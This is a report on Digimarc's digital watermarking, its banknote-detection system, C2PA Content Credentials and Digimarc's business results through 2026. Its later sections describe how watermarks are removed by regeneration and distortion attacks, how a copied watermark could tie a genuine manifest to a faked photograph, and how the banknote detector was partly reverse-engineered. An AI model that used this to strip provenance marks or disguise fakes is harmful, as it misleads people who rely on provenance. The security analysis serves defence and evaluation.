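# Digimarc and digital watermarking for AI content provenance

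## Digimarc from 1995 to 2026: banknotes, patents and the turn to AI

AI systems can now make pictures, voices and video that people struggle to tell from recordings of real events. One response is to attach a record to each file stating who or what made it. That record is usually stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive data kept alongside the picture or sound, but metadata is easily lost. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and some websites strip it from uploaded files. Digimarc Corporation, a small company in Beaverton, Oregon, sells technology that hides a signal in the picture, sound or print itself. Since 2023 it has argued that such a signal can lead people back to a lost record.

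A *digital watermark* is a change to pixels, sound or print that software can read and people should not notice. The data it carries is the *payload*, often just a short identifier that points to a fuller record elsewhere. A *detector* is software that looks for a watermark and reads its payload. *Provenance* is the recorded origin and editing history of a piece of content. *Content Credentials* is the public name for digitally signed provenance records made under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body.

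Digimarc had worked on watermarks for more than 25 years, nearly all of that time for other uses, before it turned to AI content provenance. Its largest customer is a group of central banks, and its newest big product protects gift cards.

### From a Photoshop plug-in to product codes

Geoff Rhoads founded Digimarc in 1995. Its first product, released the next year, was a watermarking plug-in bundled with Adobe Photoshop and graphics programs from Corel and Micrografx. Bruce Davis became chief executive in 1997, the year of the company's first watermarking patent. Digimarc went public in 1999, raising more than $90 million, and signed up the central banks the same year.

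Digimarc then moved into identity documents. In 2001 it bought a business from Polaroid that grew to supply secure driver licences for 37 US states. It sold that business in 2008 and went back to watermarks. Shares in the present corporation began trading on Nasdaq in October 2008, according to Digimarc's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

Davis retired in 2021, and Riley McCormack, the board's lead director, took over. Within months he agreed to buy EVRYTHNG, a London software company that gives physical products an online record. The purchase closed in January 2022 and allowed Digimarc to sell both the mark on a package and the online database behind it.

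### How the banknote system works

In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, began to worry about colour copiers and scanners, and set up a study group on reproduction technology. According to Currency News, the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) grew out of this study group. The CBCDG now has 36 member central banks and note-printing authorities. Its main product is the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), which was introduced in 2004 and is based on Digimarc's watermark.

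Each country's issuing authority chooses the security features for its own currency, and the CDS is one option. If the authority adopts it, the watermark becomes part of the note's artwork at the design stage, so every genuine note of that design is printed with the mark.

The detectors are built into other companies' products. Leading hardware and software makers have adopted the system voluntarily, according to CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the group works with them so that customers notice no loss of performance.

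When someone scans a protected note or opens a picture of one in an image editor, the detector finds the mark and the product blocks the job. *Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004) describes the error message users see, which links to rulesforuse.org, the central banks' website on the legal limits to reproducing money. The CBCDG tells users that the system does not track what they do with their computers.

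The detection algorithm is secret, but Murdoch partly reverse-engineered it by automatically generating test images and checking which ones the software identified as currency. The system also affects people who are not counterfeiters. Some graphic designers complained early on that it would interfere with lawful work with pictures of money, and in 2020 a Photoshop user got the banknote warning for an already altered image that Adobe itself was distributing.

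The Digimarc watermark is separate from the EURion constellation, though people often confuse the two. EURion is a pattern of small rings printed on various banknotes, and some colour copiers respond to it. Anyone who knows the pattern can spot it by eye, but finding the Digimarc watermark takes a detector.

### How far the banknotes are a precedent for AI

Digimarc tells investors that the watermarking in its commercial products is the same technology that protects hundreds of billions of banknotes in circulation. The comparison has some merit, since the CDS is evidence that a hidden mark can survive printing and then scanning on an ordinary consumer machine, and that manufacturers will sometimes build in a detector even when no law requires it.

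The analogy with banknotes is limited because a central bank controls every genuine note of its currency and can mark all of them, while nobody has that control over AI content. Many companies run image and voice generators, and some developers publish downloadable models whose users decide whether to add a watermark. Someone who wants to pass off a fake as a photograph has good reason to leave it out. An unmarked picture might therefore be a real photograph, the output of a generator that never marked it, or a marked image whose watermark someone has removed.

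A banknote counterfeiter wants a faithful copy of an object that already carries the mark, and has to get it past a scanner or an editing program. Someone faking a news photograph starts with a new file and wants it to have either no mark or one stolen from a trustworthy source. The detectors also have different jobs. A banknote detector only has to stop the copying, while a provenance detector has to read a payload, fetch the right record and show it to a person, who may not care about it.

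The central banks also had to persuade the makers of printers, scanners and imaging software to include detectors. Those companies had a reason to agree, because they didn't want their products associated with forged money. For AI content, the detectors would need to be in social networks, browsers, phones and messaging apps, whose owners have weaker reasons to add them.

Even for banknotes, it is hard to say how much the watermark helps prevent counterfeiting. The CBCDG describes overall counterfeiting as low, but it also describes the CDS as one of several layers of protection, so the low level could be due in large part to the paper, the inks and the police. CBCDG's *Banknotes & Counterfeit Deterrence* presents the system as a deterrent, which seems the right word because the system does not stop a counterfeiter whose software lacks the detector.

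The banknote precedent fits best where one organisation makes all the content and also has some influence over the machines that read it. A company that watermarks everything its AI generator produces roughly meets the first condition, since it can vouch for its own output, but it has no control over anyone else's.

Digimarc earned 41% of its 2025 revenue from its central-bank contract for the banknote system. It signed this development and licence agreement in December 2012 with the Bank for International Settlements, the Basel institution that serves central banks. The contract was extended early ten years later and now runs to the end of 2029. However, the budget is set each year, and in 2025 it was $1.8 million lower than in 2024.

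### Patents and what they earn

At the end of 2025, Digimarc had about 720 US and foreign patents and pending applications. It could enforce fewer than that, because an application can't be enforced until a patent office grants it. Each patent lasts about 20 years from its filing date. The earliest began to expire in 2012, and the rest expire between 2026 and 2040. To save money, the company has also been selling or abandoning patents and applications it considers non-core.

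Anyone may now use the methods in Digimarc's oldest patents, and a developer who wants a watermark can try to design around the newer ones. Digimarc lists AI models that create and detect watermarks among the technologies competing with its own. It also warns investors that the US Supreme Court narrowed the scope for software patents in 2014, and that rivals can ask the US patent office to reconsider patents it has already granted. The portfolio isn't worthless, but AI companies are unlikely to have to pay Digimarc in order to use watermarks.

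Digimarc has signed substantial licensing deals before. In 2009 it licensed patents to Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, and the two signed agreements for two jointly owned companies. In 2010 it signed a patent rights agreement with IV Digital Multimedia Inventions, an affiliate of the patent investor Intellectual Ventures, and a second agreement granting some rights back to Digimarc.

Patent licensing now brings in much less than Digimarc's main business. The company counts the fees as part of subscription revenue and describes them as a lesser part of it, but they can still have a large effect on a quarter's results. Digimarc (2026) reported $1.4 million of patent licence fees for the fourth quarter of 2025, about a quarter of that period's subscription revenue of $5.3 million. The company emphasised that it had reached a profit of $1.0 million in the same quarter on its adjusted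 measure, which leaves out various non-cash and one-off items. Without the licence fees, that would have been a loss of roughly $0.4 million. Under ordinary accounting rules, the quarter showed a loss of $4.2 million even with the fees.

Digimarc did not name the licensee. No AI developer is publicly known to hold a licence to its patents.

### McCormack's strategy, 2021 to 2026

McCormack's first plan was product digitization, which meant giving each physical item a machine-readable identity, by watermark or QR code, and keeping the data about it online. The plan included the EVRYTHNG purchase and HolyGrail 2.0, a European project to sort plastic packaging for recycling by reading watermarks on it. The reported detection rate in a 2022 trial was 99%, and another trial in Swisttal, Germany, in April 2025 confirmed accurate sorting under real conditions. But the trials did not lead to steady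 orders. Digimarc's fees ended with the project work, and the company warns that the successor project, HolyGrail 2030, may not produce the expected sales.

From 2023 Digimarc also marketed its technology for AI-made media, with a product called Digimarc Validate and work on the C2PA standard. In 2024 the company lost $39.0 million on revenue of $38.4 million.

On 26 February 2025, Digimarc announced a reorganization that affected 96 employees. By the end of the year it had 110 full-time staff. Spending on research, development and engineering fell from $26.2 million in 2024 to $20.5 million in 2025. McCormack told investors that the company would now concentrate on three areas, which AllMind AI's *Q2 2025 Digimarc Corp Earnings Call* lists as retail loss prevention, product authentication and digital authentication.

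Two large customers' contracts also expired that year, one in April and one in October, reducing annual recurring revenue (ARR) by a total of $6.6 million. ARR is the yearly value of subscription fees from all commercial contracts in force on a given day. Shareholders sued, alleging that the company had misled them about whether a commercial contract would be renewed. Digimarc said in March 2026 that the cases were at an early stage and that it believed it had defences.

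Digimarc put retail first among the three areas, and gift cards first within retail. Thieves tamper with cards on the rack and wait for a customer to load money onto them. Digimarc adds a security layer that the shop's scanner checks at the till, so that tampered cards are not activated. In December 2025 the company reported that its first deployment had seen no fraud and that every secured card had activated properly. These figures come from Digimarc itself and cover one early customer. The first risk listed in the company's annual report is that retailers might not adopt the product.

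Digital authentication was the part of the plan closest to AI. On the call for the second quarter of 2025, management said a "twin catalyst of AI models and content credentials" was opening up the market, but described gift cards as the greatest near-term opportunity, according to Dafinchi AI's *DMRC (2025 - Q2)*. By October McCormack was calling digital authentication a "nascent" market in the third-quarter results (Digimarc, 2025). MarketBeat's (2025) automated summary of that quarter's investor call lists four uses the company was concentrating on: finding the source of leaks, checking that staff follow internal rules, preventing piracy and monitoring royalties. According to the summary, the revenue was still some way off.

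Those four uses do not include telling the public whether a picture was generated by AI, although Digimarc does sell a product for provenance and authenticity and lists it in the annual report next to the others. Like the banknote work, the four uses can give a customer some value without anyone else's cooperation. A film studio looking for a leak, for example, marks its own copies and runs its own detector. That is far easier to sell than a watermark that is useful only once generators, platforms and viewers all take part.

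### The position under Carreiro

Paul Carreiro, who came from the software company Elemica, became chief executive on 6 July 2026, and McCormack stayed on the board. In Digimarc's announcement, Carreiro said AI was speeding up the manipulation of goods and digital content, and he described the ability to verify what is authentic as future infrastructure. Five weeks later he presented his first results under the headline "Narrowing our Aperture to Accelerate", with a statement about retail and consumer packaged goods.

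The new sales organisation follows the same two lines, according to Quartr's *Digimarc (DMRC) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The gift-card product was live with Schnucks, an American grocery chain, and more than 31 retailers were in discussions or trials. In consumer goods, the main project was a rollout of web-linked product codes across 45,000 items, which, like the gift-card product, does not depend on AI provenance.

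The figures below come from Digimarc's annual report and its quarterly results, including those for the first quarter (Digimarc, 2026) and the second quarter (Digimarc, 2026).

| Period | Revenue | Net loss | ARR at end of period | Cash and securities at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $38.4m | $39.0m | $20.0m | $28.7m |
| 2025 | $33.9m | $32.3m | $13.7m | $12.9m |
| First quarter 2026 | $7.6m | $7.0m | $15.0m | $10.0m |
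| Second quarter 2026 | $7.4m | $12.1m | $11.6m | $8.8m |

The second-quarter loss includes $5.4 million for speeding up McCormack's share awards and $0.7 million for his severance pay, which make it look worse than it was. The fall in annual recurring revenue (ARR) is more serious. ARR was $15.9 million a year earlier. The contract that expired in October 2025 reduced it by $3.1 million, and another customer cut its contract by $2.6 million in June 2026. New and expanded contracts offset only $1.5 million of these losses. In March, McCormack had forecast significant ARR growth for 2026, but by August the company expected that growth to come later, with no material gain from gift cards until around the end of the year.

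Digimarc used $1.0 million of cash in the second quarter, down from $5.0 million a year earlier. At the second-quarter rate, its reserves would last about two years. It had also set up a programme to sell new shares.

The table ends in June. *Digimarc (DMRC) Expected to Post Earnings on Thursday* (Lincoln, 2026) gave 29 October as the likely date for third-quarter results. Analysts expected revenue of $6.23 million and a loss of 37 cents a share, which would be a further drop of more than $1 million in quarterly revenue.

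It is unclear how much of Digimarc's revenue comes from AI provenance. The company breaks its revenue down by subscriptions and services, commercial and government customers, and domestic and international sales, but doesn't list AI provenance separately. That revenue must be part of the $19.8 million in commercial revenue for 2025, which also includes retail, packaging, recycling, patent licences and everything else the company sells to businesses.

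## How a Digimarc watermark recovers lost Content Credentials

A watermark must be too faint for people to notice but strong enough for software to read after someone compresses or resizes the picture. The simplest textbook method shows why software can read a weak signal spread over a great many pixels, though it is not Digimarc's full method.

### A textbook watermark

Treat a greyscale image as a long list of pixel values x, each between 0 (black) and 255 (white). The embedding software has a secret pattern w of the same length, made of +1s and −1s in random order. It multiplies the pattern by a small strength α and adds it to the picture:

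y = x + αw

With α = 2, every pixel becomes two grey levels lighter or darker, which is hard to see. To look for the mark, the detector subtracts the picture's average brightness, multiplies each pixel by the matching entry of w, and averages the results over all N pixels:

score = (1/N) Σ yᵢwᵢ = α + (1/N) Σ xᵢwᵢ

The first term is α because +1 and −1 both square to 1, so the mark contributes the same amount at every pixel. The second term comes from the picture. Its pixel values are added with random signs and mostly cancel, leaving noise of typical size σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values.

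For an image of 512 by 512 pixels with σ = 50, the noise is 50/512, or about 0.1. A marked image scores about 2 and an unmarked one about 0, so the detector will hardly ever confuse them.

So far the detector can only tell whether the mark is there. To carry a payload of 64 bits, the software gives each bit its own 4,096 pixels and adds the pattern there for a 1 or subtracts it for a 0. Each bit scores about +2 or −2, but the noise rises to 50/64, or about 0.78, because there are fewer pixels to average over. If the noise follows a normal distribution, it flips about 0.5% of bits by pushing their scores past zero. With 64 bits per image, more than a quarter of images would have at least one error. One wrong bit in an identifier leads to the wrong record or to none, so practical systems need error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits that let the detector correct some errors.

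Now suppose an edit weakens the mark from α = 2 to α = 0.5 without changing the noise. The detector misreads about 26% of the bits, or 17 of the 64. Even an ideal code could recover only about 11 bits of reliable data from these readings. But a detector looking for one known pattern across the whole image would still score 0.5 against noise of 0.1. Software may therefore be able to tell that a picture is marked even when it can't read the identifier needed to find the lost record.

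### What Digimarc's patents add

The textbook detector works only if each entry of w is matched to the right pixel. Cropping a single column from the left edge pairs every pixel with the wrong entry, so the score falls to about zero even though nearly all of the mark is still there. Resizing or slightly rotating the picture has the same effect.

The method in Digimarc's *Determining transformations of media signals with embedded code signals*, a patent from the company's early years, deals with this by adding a known orientation signal. It is a set of points in the image's Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. The points are best placed at middle frequencies, because low ones may be visible and high ones are harder to recover. The detector then works backwards to find out what has happened to the picture:

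1. It cuts the picture into square blocks, for example 128 by 128 pixels, and computes the strength of each wave pattern in a block. Shifting the picture sideways barely affects these strengths.
2. It redraws them on a log-polar grid, where one axis is the angle and the other is the logarithm of the distance from the centre. Rotating the picture moves the points along the angle axis. Enlarging it by a factor s moves them along the other axis by log s.
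3. It slides the known set of points over this grid until it finds the best match, which gives the rotation and the scale.
4. It undoes both changes and searches for the remaining sideways or vertical shift.

Once the picture is lined up again, the detector can read the payload.

Other Digimarc patents use repetition, including *Computing distortion of media signals using embedded data with repetitive structure*, which covers watermarks laid out as identical tiles. When software compares an image marked this way with shifted copies of itself, the tiles produce a regular set of faint peaks, whose spacing and angle reveal any resizing or rotation. Repetition also helps when someone has cropped the image, but it makes the pattern easier for an attacker to estimate.

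In a patent application filed in June 2001, Brunk and Sharma combined a repeated reference signal with quantization, a different way of hiding the message. The software rounds values in the image to one set of levels to encode a 0 and another to encode a 1, instead of adding a pattern. This avoids much of the interference that the picture causes in the textbook method.

These patents are about 25 years old, and Digimarc's current products may work differently. The patents also don't show how often a watermark survives being shared on a particular social network.

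### Following one photograph through C2PA

Suppose a photojournalist edits a picture in a program that supports Content Credentials and watermarking. *Durable Content Credentials*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, describes the steps. The program first embeds a watermark whose payload holds a short identifier and a pointer to the full record. The program has to add the watermark before the signature because the watermark changes the pixels.

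The program then builds the manifest, the signed data packet that holds a Content Credential. According to C2PA (2025), a manifest has three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, such as which camera took the picture or what edits someone made. The claim ties these assertions to the signer, and a digital signature makes later tampering detectable.

Every standard manifest must include a *hard binding*. This is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file's bytes that changes if any of those bytes change. The calculation can leave out parts of the file, such as the space that holds the manifest.

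The program also records the watermark's identifier as a *soft binding*, which is used to find the manifest of an altered copy. A fingerprint, computed from the picture's content without adding anything to it, can also be a soft binding. The C2PA specification forbids using a soft binding as a hard one. A soft binding still matches after the file has changed, so it can't prove that nobody changed the file.

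Finally, the program signs the manifest, embeds it in the file and sends a copy to an online database called a manifest repository. The Initiative calls the result a *durable* Content Credential.

The photojournalist now posts the picture on a social network, which strips the metadata and recompresses the image. A reader's browser extension finds no manifest, so it uses the lookup service that C2PA defines for this situation:

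1. The detector reads the identifier from the pixels. C2PA keeps a public list of supported watermarking and fingerprinting methods, so that different companies' software can refer to them by the same names.
2. The extension sends the identifier and the name of the method to a repository, which returns the reference numbers of any matching manifests.
3. The extension downloads the manifest and checks its signature.
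4. It computes a fingerprint of the picture on the screen and compares it with the one stored in the manifest. This guards against a misread identifier, or a watermark that someone copied from another picture.

Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* follows the same order for Adobe's own repository.

Recompression has changed the bytes, so the hard binding, a hash in the recovered manifest, won't match the reader's copy and is of little use. The reader still has a record that nobody has altered since it was signed, and the software's estimate that the record belongs to this picture. That is weaker evidence than an intact file provides, but much better than no record.

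The same lookup can expose a swapped manifest. If someone replaces the photojournalist's manifest with their own but leaves the watermark intact, the extension can compare the embedded manifest with the one from the repository. A more careful forger could destroy the original watermark, add a new one and register a false manifest for it. C2PA expects viewers to notice who signed the false manifest, but this only helps if they know who should have signed it.

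### When recovery fails

If the repository is offline, the extension cannot look up the identifier, which alone does not tell the reader who made the picture or whether AI was involved. Digimarc advertises cloud-based credentials that are always available, but someone has to keep paying for the servers for as long as the picture circulates. C2PA's interface also allows a repository's operator to delete a manifest or link an existing identifier to an updated one. Keeping copies in more than one repository reduces the risk. Some photographers may not want any copy online for privacy reasons, and they have to give up this kind of recovery.

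A browser without a suitable detector can't read the identifier. It may be able to upload the picture to a repository that runs the detector, or search by fingerprint. Uploading takes more bandwidth and reveals the picture to the repository's operator, while fingerprint matches are never certain.

A reader might also recover an old picture's manifest and find that it no longer passes validation, because a manifest without a trusted time-stamp is valid only until the signer's certificate expires.

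In many of these cases the reader will see no credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains that the picture may never have had any or something may have stripped them, and recommends caution with such content. But the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts advise in *Content Credentials* (2025) that missing provenance shouldn't automatically make a picture less trustworthy, because people may withhold it for legitimate reasons. The agencies' advice is the better default while so many honest pictures have no credentials.

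The hardest case is a picture that someone altered after signing. Suppose a forger replaces one face in the photojournalist's marked picture. The watermark may well survive in the rest of the image and lead to the genuine manifest that the photojournalist signed. The fingerprint check might not catch the change, because a fingerprint has to tolerate small differences to match compressed copies. If the manifest includes a thumbnail of the original, the reader can compare it with the altered picture by eye.

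Digimarc's *C2PA 2.1* (2024) gives the example of a woman who sees a reporter's image on X, recovers its manifest and is reassured. She would have good reason to be reassured only after comparing the image with the record and deciding that she trusts the signer. An intact credential shows who signed the statements about the image and that nobody has tampered with them, but it does not establish that the image is truthful.

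### Digimarc's part in the standard

Digimarc was already a C2PA member in November 2023, when it published *How Digital Watermarks Strengthen C2PA Content Credentials* (2023) and a demonstration of watermarks recovering stripped or swapped manifests. The exact date it joined is unclear. In *C2PA and Digital Watermarks* (2024), published in February, Digimarc wrote only that it had joined "a few years ago". It also wrote that it was leading a new watermarking group with Adobe.

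Version 2.0 of the standard, released in January 2024, already had a uniform way to record that someone had added a watermark. Version 2.1 followed later that year with fuller support, including the list of supported methods, the lookup service and a way to record which method a watermark used. Digimarc and Adobe co-chaired the task force behind this work, so it is hard to say how much of it to credit to Digimarc. The standard is deliberately open to any vendor, so Digimarc's competitors can offer the same kind of recovery.

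It is unclear whether Digimarc still co-chairs the task force. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks* identifies Dom Guinard as the co-chair and an adviser to Digimarc. He was previously the company's vice-president of innovation. In a webinar Digimarc published, however, he appears under the name of SSL.com, which issues digital certificates, and leaves the watermarking part to a Digimarc specialist.

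The embassy is one of the few public examples of the system in use. It puts Digimarc watermarks and Content Credentials on all the images of US officers that it shares on social media, and provides a website where anyone can upload an image to check it. The embassy marks its own images, as banknote issuers do, so people can use the website to confirm the embassy's pictures but not to tell whether an unmarked image is fake.

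The equivalent tool for the general public is a browser extension. Digimarc released one for Google Chrome in November 2023 and called it the industry's first open-source extension for validating C2PA manifests. That version checked signatures and certificates and put a "CR" pin on images that had a manifest, but it could not yet use a watermark to recover a missing manifest.

By August 2024 the company was showing an extension that could do this for images on X. In October Digimarc (2024) announced an implementation for C2PA 2.1, which it again described as the industry's first, through its product Digimarc Validate. C2PA had reached version 2.4 by July 2026.

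A browser extension still has to identify which company's watermark to look for. Digimarc and Adobe jointly demonstrated a way to do this in 2025, described in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*. Each picture carries two watermarks. One holds the identifier, and the other, made with the open-source method TrustMark, indicates which company's detector can read the first. The extension finds the TrustMark watermark with open code, loads the right detector, and fetches the record from that company.

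The two companies tested this with both of their extensions, and the Initiative calls it the first demonstration of its kind. The method means a browser doesn't have to try every proprietary detector on every image. But it adds a second mark, and if an edit destroys the TrustMark signal, a browser that relies on it won't find the right detector. The test also involved only two cooperating companies, which is easier than coordinating a whole market.

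### Validate and AI training

Digimarc sells these marks to publishers and creators through a product called Validate. It extended Validate to digital images in September 2023, mainly to protect copyright. A customer uploads a picture before publishing it, and Validate adds a mark that the company compares to a machine-readable "©". Digimarc calls these marks SAFE, for "secure, automated, fair and efficient".

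The other half of the scheme is SAFE detection software, which Digimarc offers to AI developers and online platforms. A developer would run it over pictures collected for training, find those with an owner's mark, and leave them out or seek a licence. Digimarc argued that this would help developers avoid lawsuits and keep AI-generated pictures, which can degrade a model, out of their training data.

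The watermark doesn't stop anyone from training on a picture. The file opens and copies normally, and developers won't know the mark is there unless they run the detector. Even then, they can ignore the result. Content Credentials can also carry a "do not train" tag, as the NSA and its partners point out, but that too is only a request.

Digimarc has sometimes claimed more than this in its marketing. In its 2024 announcement, it promised creators "an unprecedented level of protection" against uses that included AI training. After training has happened, a mark could help an owner show that the developer had been given notice, and a lawyer quoted in the 2023 announcement thinks it could support a claim under US copyright law. The scheme does not protect unmarked copies of a work that are already online.

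At the 2023 launch, Digimarc said it had a growing number of partners for its detection software, but it named no AI developer among them. In February 2024 it offered free embedding and detection tools to makers of devices and chips and to content-creation platforms. The free tools make it cheaper to take part, but they give AI developers no new reason to exclude marked work.

### Tools for AI agents

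In May 2026 Digimarc introduced a server for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents connect to it through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking AI models to outside tools. An agent can use the server to sign a file it has produced, check a file it has received, or retrieve a file's history. The service signs a file only if the agent's identity, the file's integrity and the timing of the request meet set rules. The watermark is optional, for workflows where metadata might get lost.

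A month later Digimarc announced connections to agent-building platforms from LangChain, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Google and Microsoft. Digimarc said the software first checks a file's signature, then tries to follow any pointer to a provenance record, and then looks for a watermark. It returns a recommendation about whether to trust the file, and an archive called the Lineage Vault keeps the history for later audits.

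A company that runs its own agents can require them all to sign their work and check what they receive, which avoids one weakness of public provenance. The signature can show which agent produced a report, but not whether the report is correct. The watermark will probably matter less here than it does for photographs, because much of what agents exchange is text and data. The NSA and its partners describe text as particularly challenging for provenance tools. Digimarc launched the server with a small group of unnamed early partners.

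## How well watermarks resist removal and forgery, and how rival systems compare

Software may fail to find a watermark in a picture because ordinary editing destroyed it, someone removed it on purpose, or nobody added one. A forged watermark can also mislead. Digimarc has answered critics on all of these points, but some of its answers are much better than others.

### Ordinary editing

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested how well openly available watermarks survive 14 common edits, such as compression, resizing, cropping and blurring, using marked copies of 85 images. The watermarks included Adobe's TrustMark and Meta's Pixel Seal, two free alternatives to Digimarc's.

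After medium JPEG compression, the exact payload of a standard version of TrustMark was recovered from every image. Pixel Seal at its default strength got 99.8% of individual bits right, but it has no error correction, and all 256 bits were right in only 76.5% of the images. A lookup that needs the exact identifier would fail on the rest. Both marks were faint, with a PSNR of 42.1 decibels for TrustMark and 45.9 for Pixel Seal (a higher figure means a closer match to the original).

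Cropping reversed the order. When pictures were cropped to half their width and height, leaving a quarter of the area, TrustMark's readings were no more accurate than random guesses, while Pixel Seal, at a slightly weaker setting than its default, still got 82.6% of its bits right. Pixel Seal doesn't come with an error-correcting code, but if every picture had that error rate, an ideal code could get about 85 bits of reliable data out of the 256, which is enough for an identifier.

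McCormack (2023), then Digimarc's chief executive, addressed ordinary damage in *The need for standardization and ubiquity in the use of digital watermarks*. He told US senators that a good watermark covers the whole picture and repeats its information, so even heavy damage need not stop a detector from reading it. This is plausible because Digimarc's early patents describe repeated tiles and a signal for undoing rotation. Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) found in *WARP* that rotating a picture by anything other than a right angle defeated many otherwise robust marks from other systems, and that methods with explicit alignment held up better.

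Neither team tested Digimarc's watermark, though, and we found no independent test of the current product, so the only support for its robustness is the company's own claims.

### Deliberate removal

Three outside researchers, Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, tested an early Digimarc program in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* (1998). The program, PictureMarc 1.51, came bundled with Photoshop. Their free tool, StirMark, imitates the small distortions caused by printing and rescanning a picture. It could remove PictureMarc's watermarks with practically no visible loss of quality.

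A result from 1998 is weak evidence about a product that has had 28 more years of development. But anyone who has a detector can still use it to check whether an attempt to remove a watermark has worked, a problem the same paper raised. Petitcolas and colleagues considered making detection random or slow, but thought neither was satisfactory without tamper-resistant hardware.

This is awkward for Digimarc, because McCormack wanted detectors on phones, computers and televisions everywhere, which would help attackers as well as viewers. Google has been more cautious with SynthID, its watermark for AI-generated media. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) wrote that Google had opened its image checker to trusted testers, and they listed query rate limits as a possible defence. They also wrote that perfect security is impossible, so they aimed to make the main attacks difficult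 and expensive.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, give a mathematical reason for such modesty. They call a watermark *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without seriously harming the content, and *weak* if it resists only a specified set of changes. They proved that strong watermarking of AI output is impossible under two assumptions:

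- The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still as good a response to the original prompt.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good output to almost any other.

The proof assumes that the detector has few false alarms, which means it must classify most good outputs as unmarked. A long random walk among good outputs will therefore very probably end on an unmarked one, even if the attacker knows neither the secret key nor the watermarking scheme.

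Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks. It lowered average detection scores from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above the level expected for unmarked text to between 0.7 and 1.6, below the usual cut-off of 1.645. The AI model GPT-4 rated the originals better than the altered texts by an average of less than 0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1. The attack also removed two image watermarks with minor loss of quality.

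How much the theorem matters to Digimarc depends on what the attacker wants. The theorem allows for an attack that ends with a different output of equal quality, which is enough for someone who needs any convincing picture of a flood, but not for someone stealing a particular photograph. It therefore bears less directly on Digimarc's copyright customers. They are still at risk, because Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a separate proof, by Zhao and colleagues, that regenerating an image removes invisible marks in its pixels.

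Recent experiments consistently show that removing watermarks is often practical. Abud and colleagues tested 32 watermarks, including TrustMark, Pixel Seal and Meta's Video Seal, against 34 kinds of editing and attack, and none withstood them all. They used 1,000 images from each of two collections and set the detection threshold so that about one unmarked image in 10,000 would be flagged as watermarked.

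AI models that rebuild the picture damaged watermarks the most. For the great majority of marks added to finished images, they pushed detection towards zero and bit errors towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Rebuilding often changed the picture considerably as well. Tools designed for removal gave attackers a better trade-off, damaging the mark heavily but the image relatively little.

Watermarks that an AI model adds while generating the picture survived rebuilding much better. Digimarc can't use that approach for real photographs because no model generates them. Google could have used it for its own images, but chose to mark them after generation so that one system would work with any generator.

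The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* says a tool called UnMarker can remove any AI image watermark, even when the attacker doesn't know whether the image has one. That claim may be too broad, since attacks performed unevenly in WARP. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the narrower claim that the winning entry in a 2024 competition removed a variety of watermarks while keeping image quality high.

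McCormack conceded in 2023 that no single layer of security is infallible, and compared using metadata, manifests and watermarks together to backing up a deadbolt with an alarm and a guard dog. Layering helped when Kazempourradi and colleagues put images through a wider set of alterations, because a watermark and a fingerprint failed on different copies. At least one of the two succeeded on 69% of the copies, but the other 31% could not be linked to their records. The study used open tools, and Digimarc's might do better or worse.

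His other defence was secrecy. He argued that nobody should build watermarks from open-source technology, because it would help bad actors. There is some evidence for this. TrustMark's developers published a network that removes their own mark so that an owner can add a new one, and Abud and colleagues found it among the most efficient removal tools they tried.

Petitcolas and colleagues gave the standard objection to keeping a watermark's design secret. It is Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system's security should depend on a secret key and not on hiding how the system works. Murdoch showed the risk of relying on secrecy when he partially reverse-engineered the secret banknote detector. Secrecy may slow attackers down, but it also stops customers from finding out how strong the watermark is.

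### Forgery

Early Digimarc marks were easy to forge. Each PictureMarc customer had a public ID and a two-digit password, so there were at most 100 passwords to try. Petitcolas and colleagues pointed out that anyone could therefore mark pictures in another customer's name. An attacker who altered the program could also overwrite the ID in an already marked picture.

C2PA's signed manifests remove much of this problem, but a forger may still be able to attach a genuine manifest to the wrong picture.

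A forger could make a fake photograph of a riot look like a news agency's work by copying the watermark from one of the agency's real photographs into it. Looking up the watermark would then return the agency's genuine manifest, and software that made no further checks would show the agency's name next to the fake.

Digimarc's published replies don't address this case. Its 2023 demonstration covered only stripped and swapped manifests. McCormack said the information in a mark should be encrypted, but a forger can copy encrypted information without decrypting it.

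The fingerprint and thumbnail checks are the better protection. A fake image of a riot doesn't look like the agency's original image of a press conference, so either check should catch the swap. The checks are weaker when the fake closely resembles the original, and Nemecek and colleagues warn that attackers can also craft content whose fingerprint matches a legitimate one. A person looking at the thumbnail is harder to fool that way, if the software displays it.

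The order of watermarking and fingerprinting also matters. ISCC is the only open fingerprint standard on C2PA's list of supported methods. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that adding a watermark changed the ISCC code of 62% of images so much that it no longer matched the original's. If a publisher fingerprints an image before watermarking it, the check could therefore reject genuine copies.

Detectors can also mistake unmarked images for marked ones without any forgery. TrustMark's detectors did so for between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. Most of these errors should be harmless if the software then looks up the payload. TrustMark's payload had 61 bits in this test, or about 2.3 billion billion possible values, so a random one would almost never match a real record. The errors are dangerous when software reports "watermark found" without a lookup.

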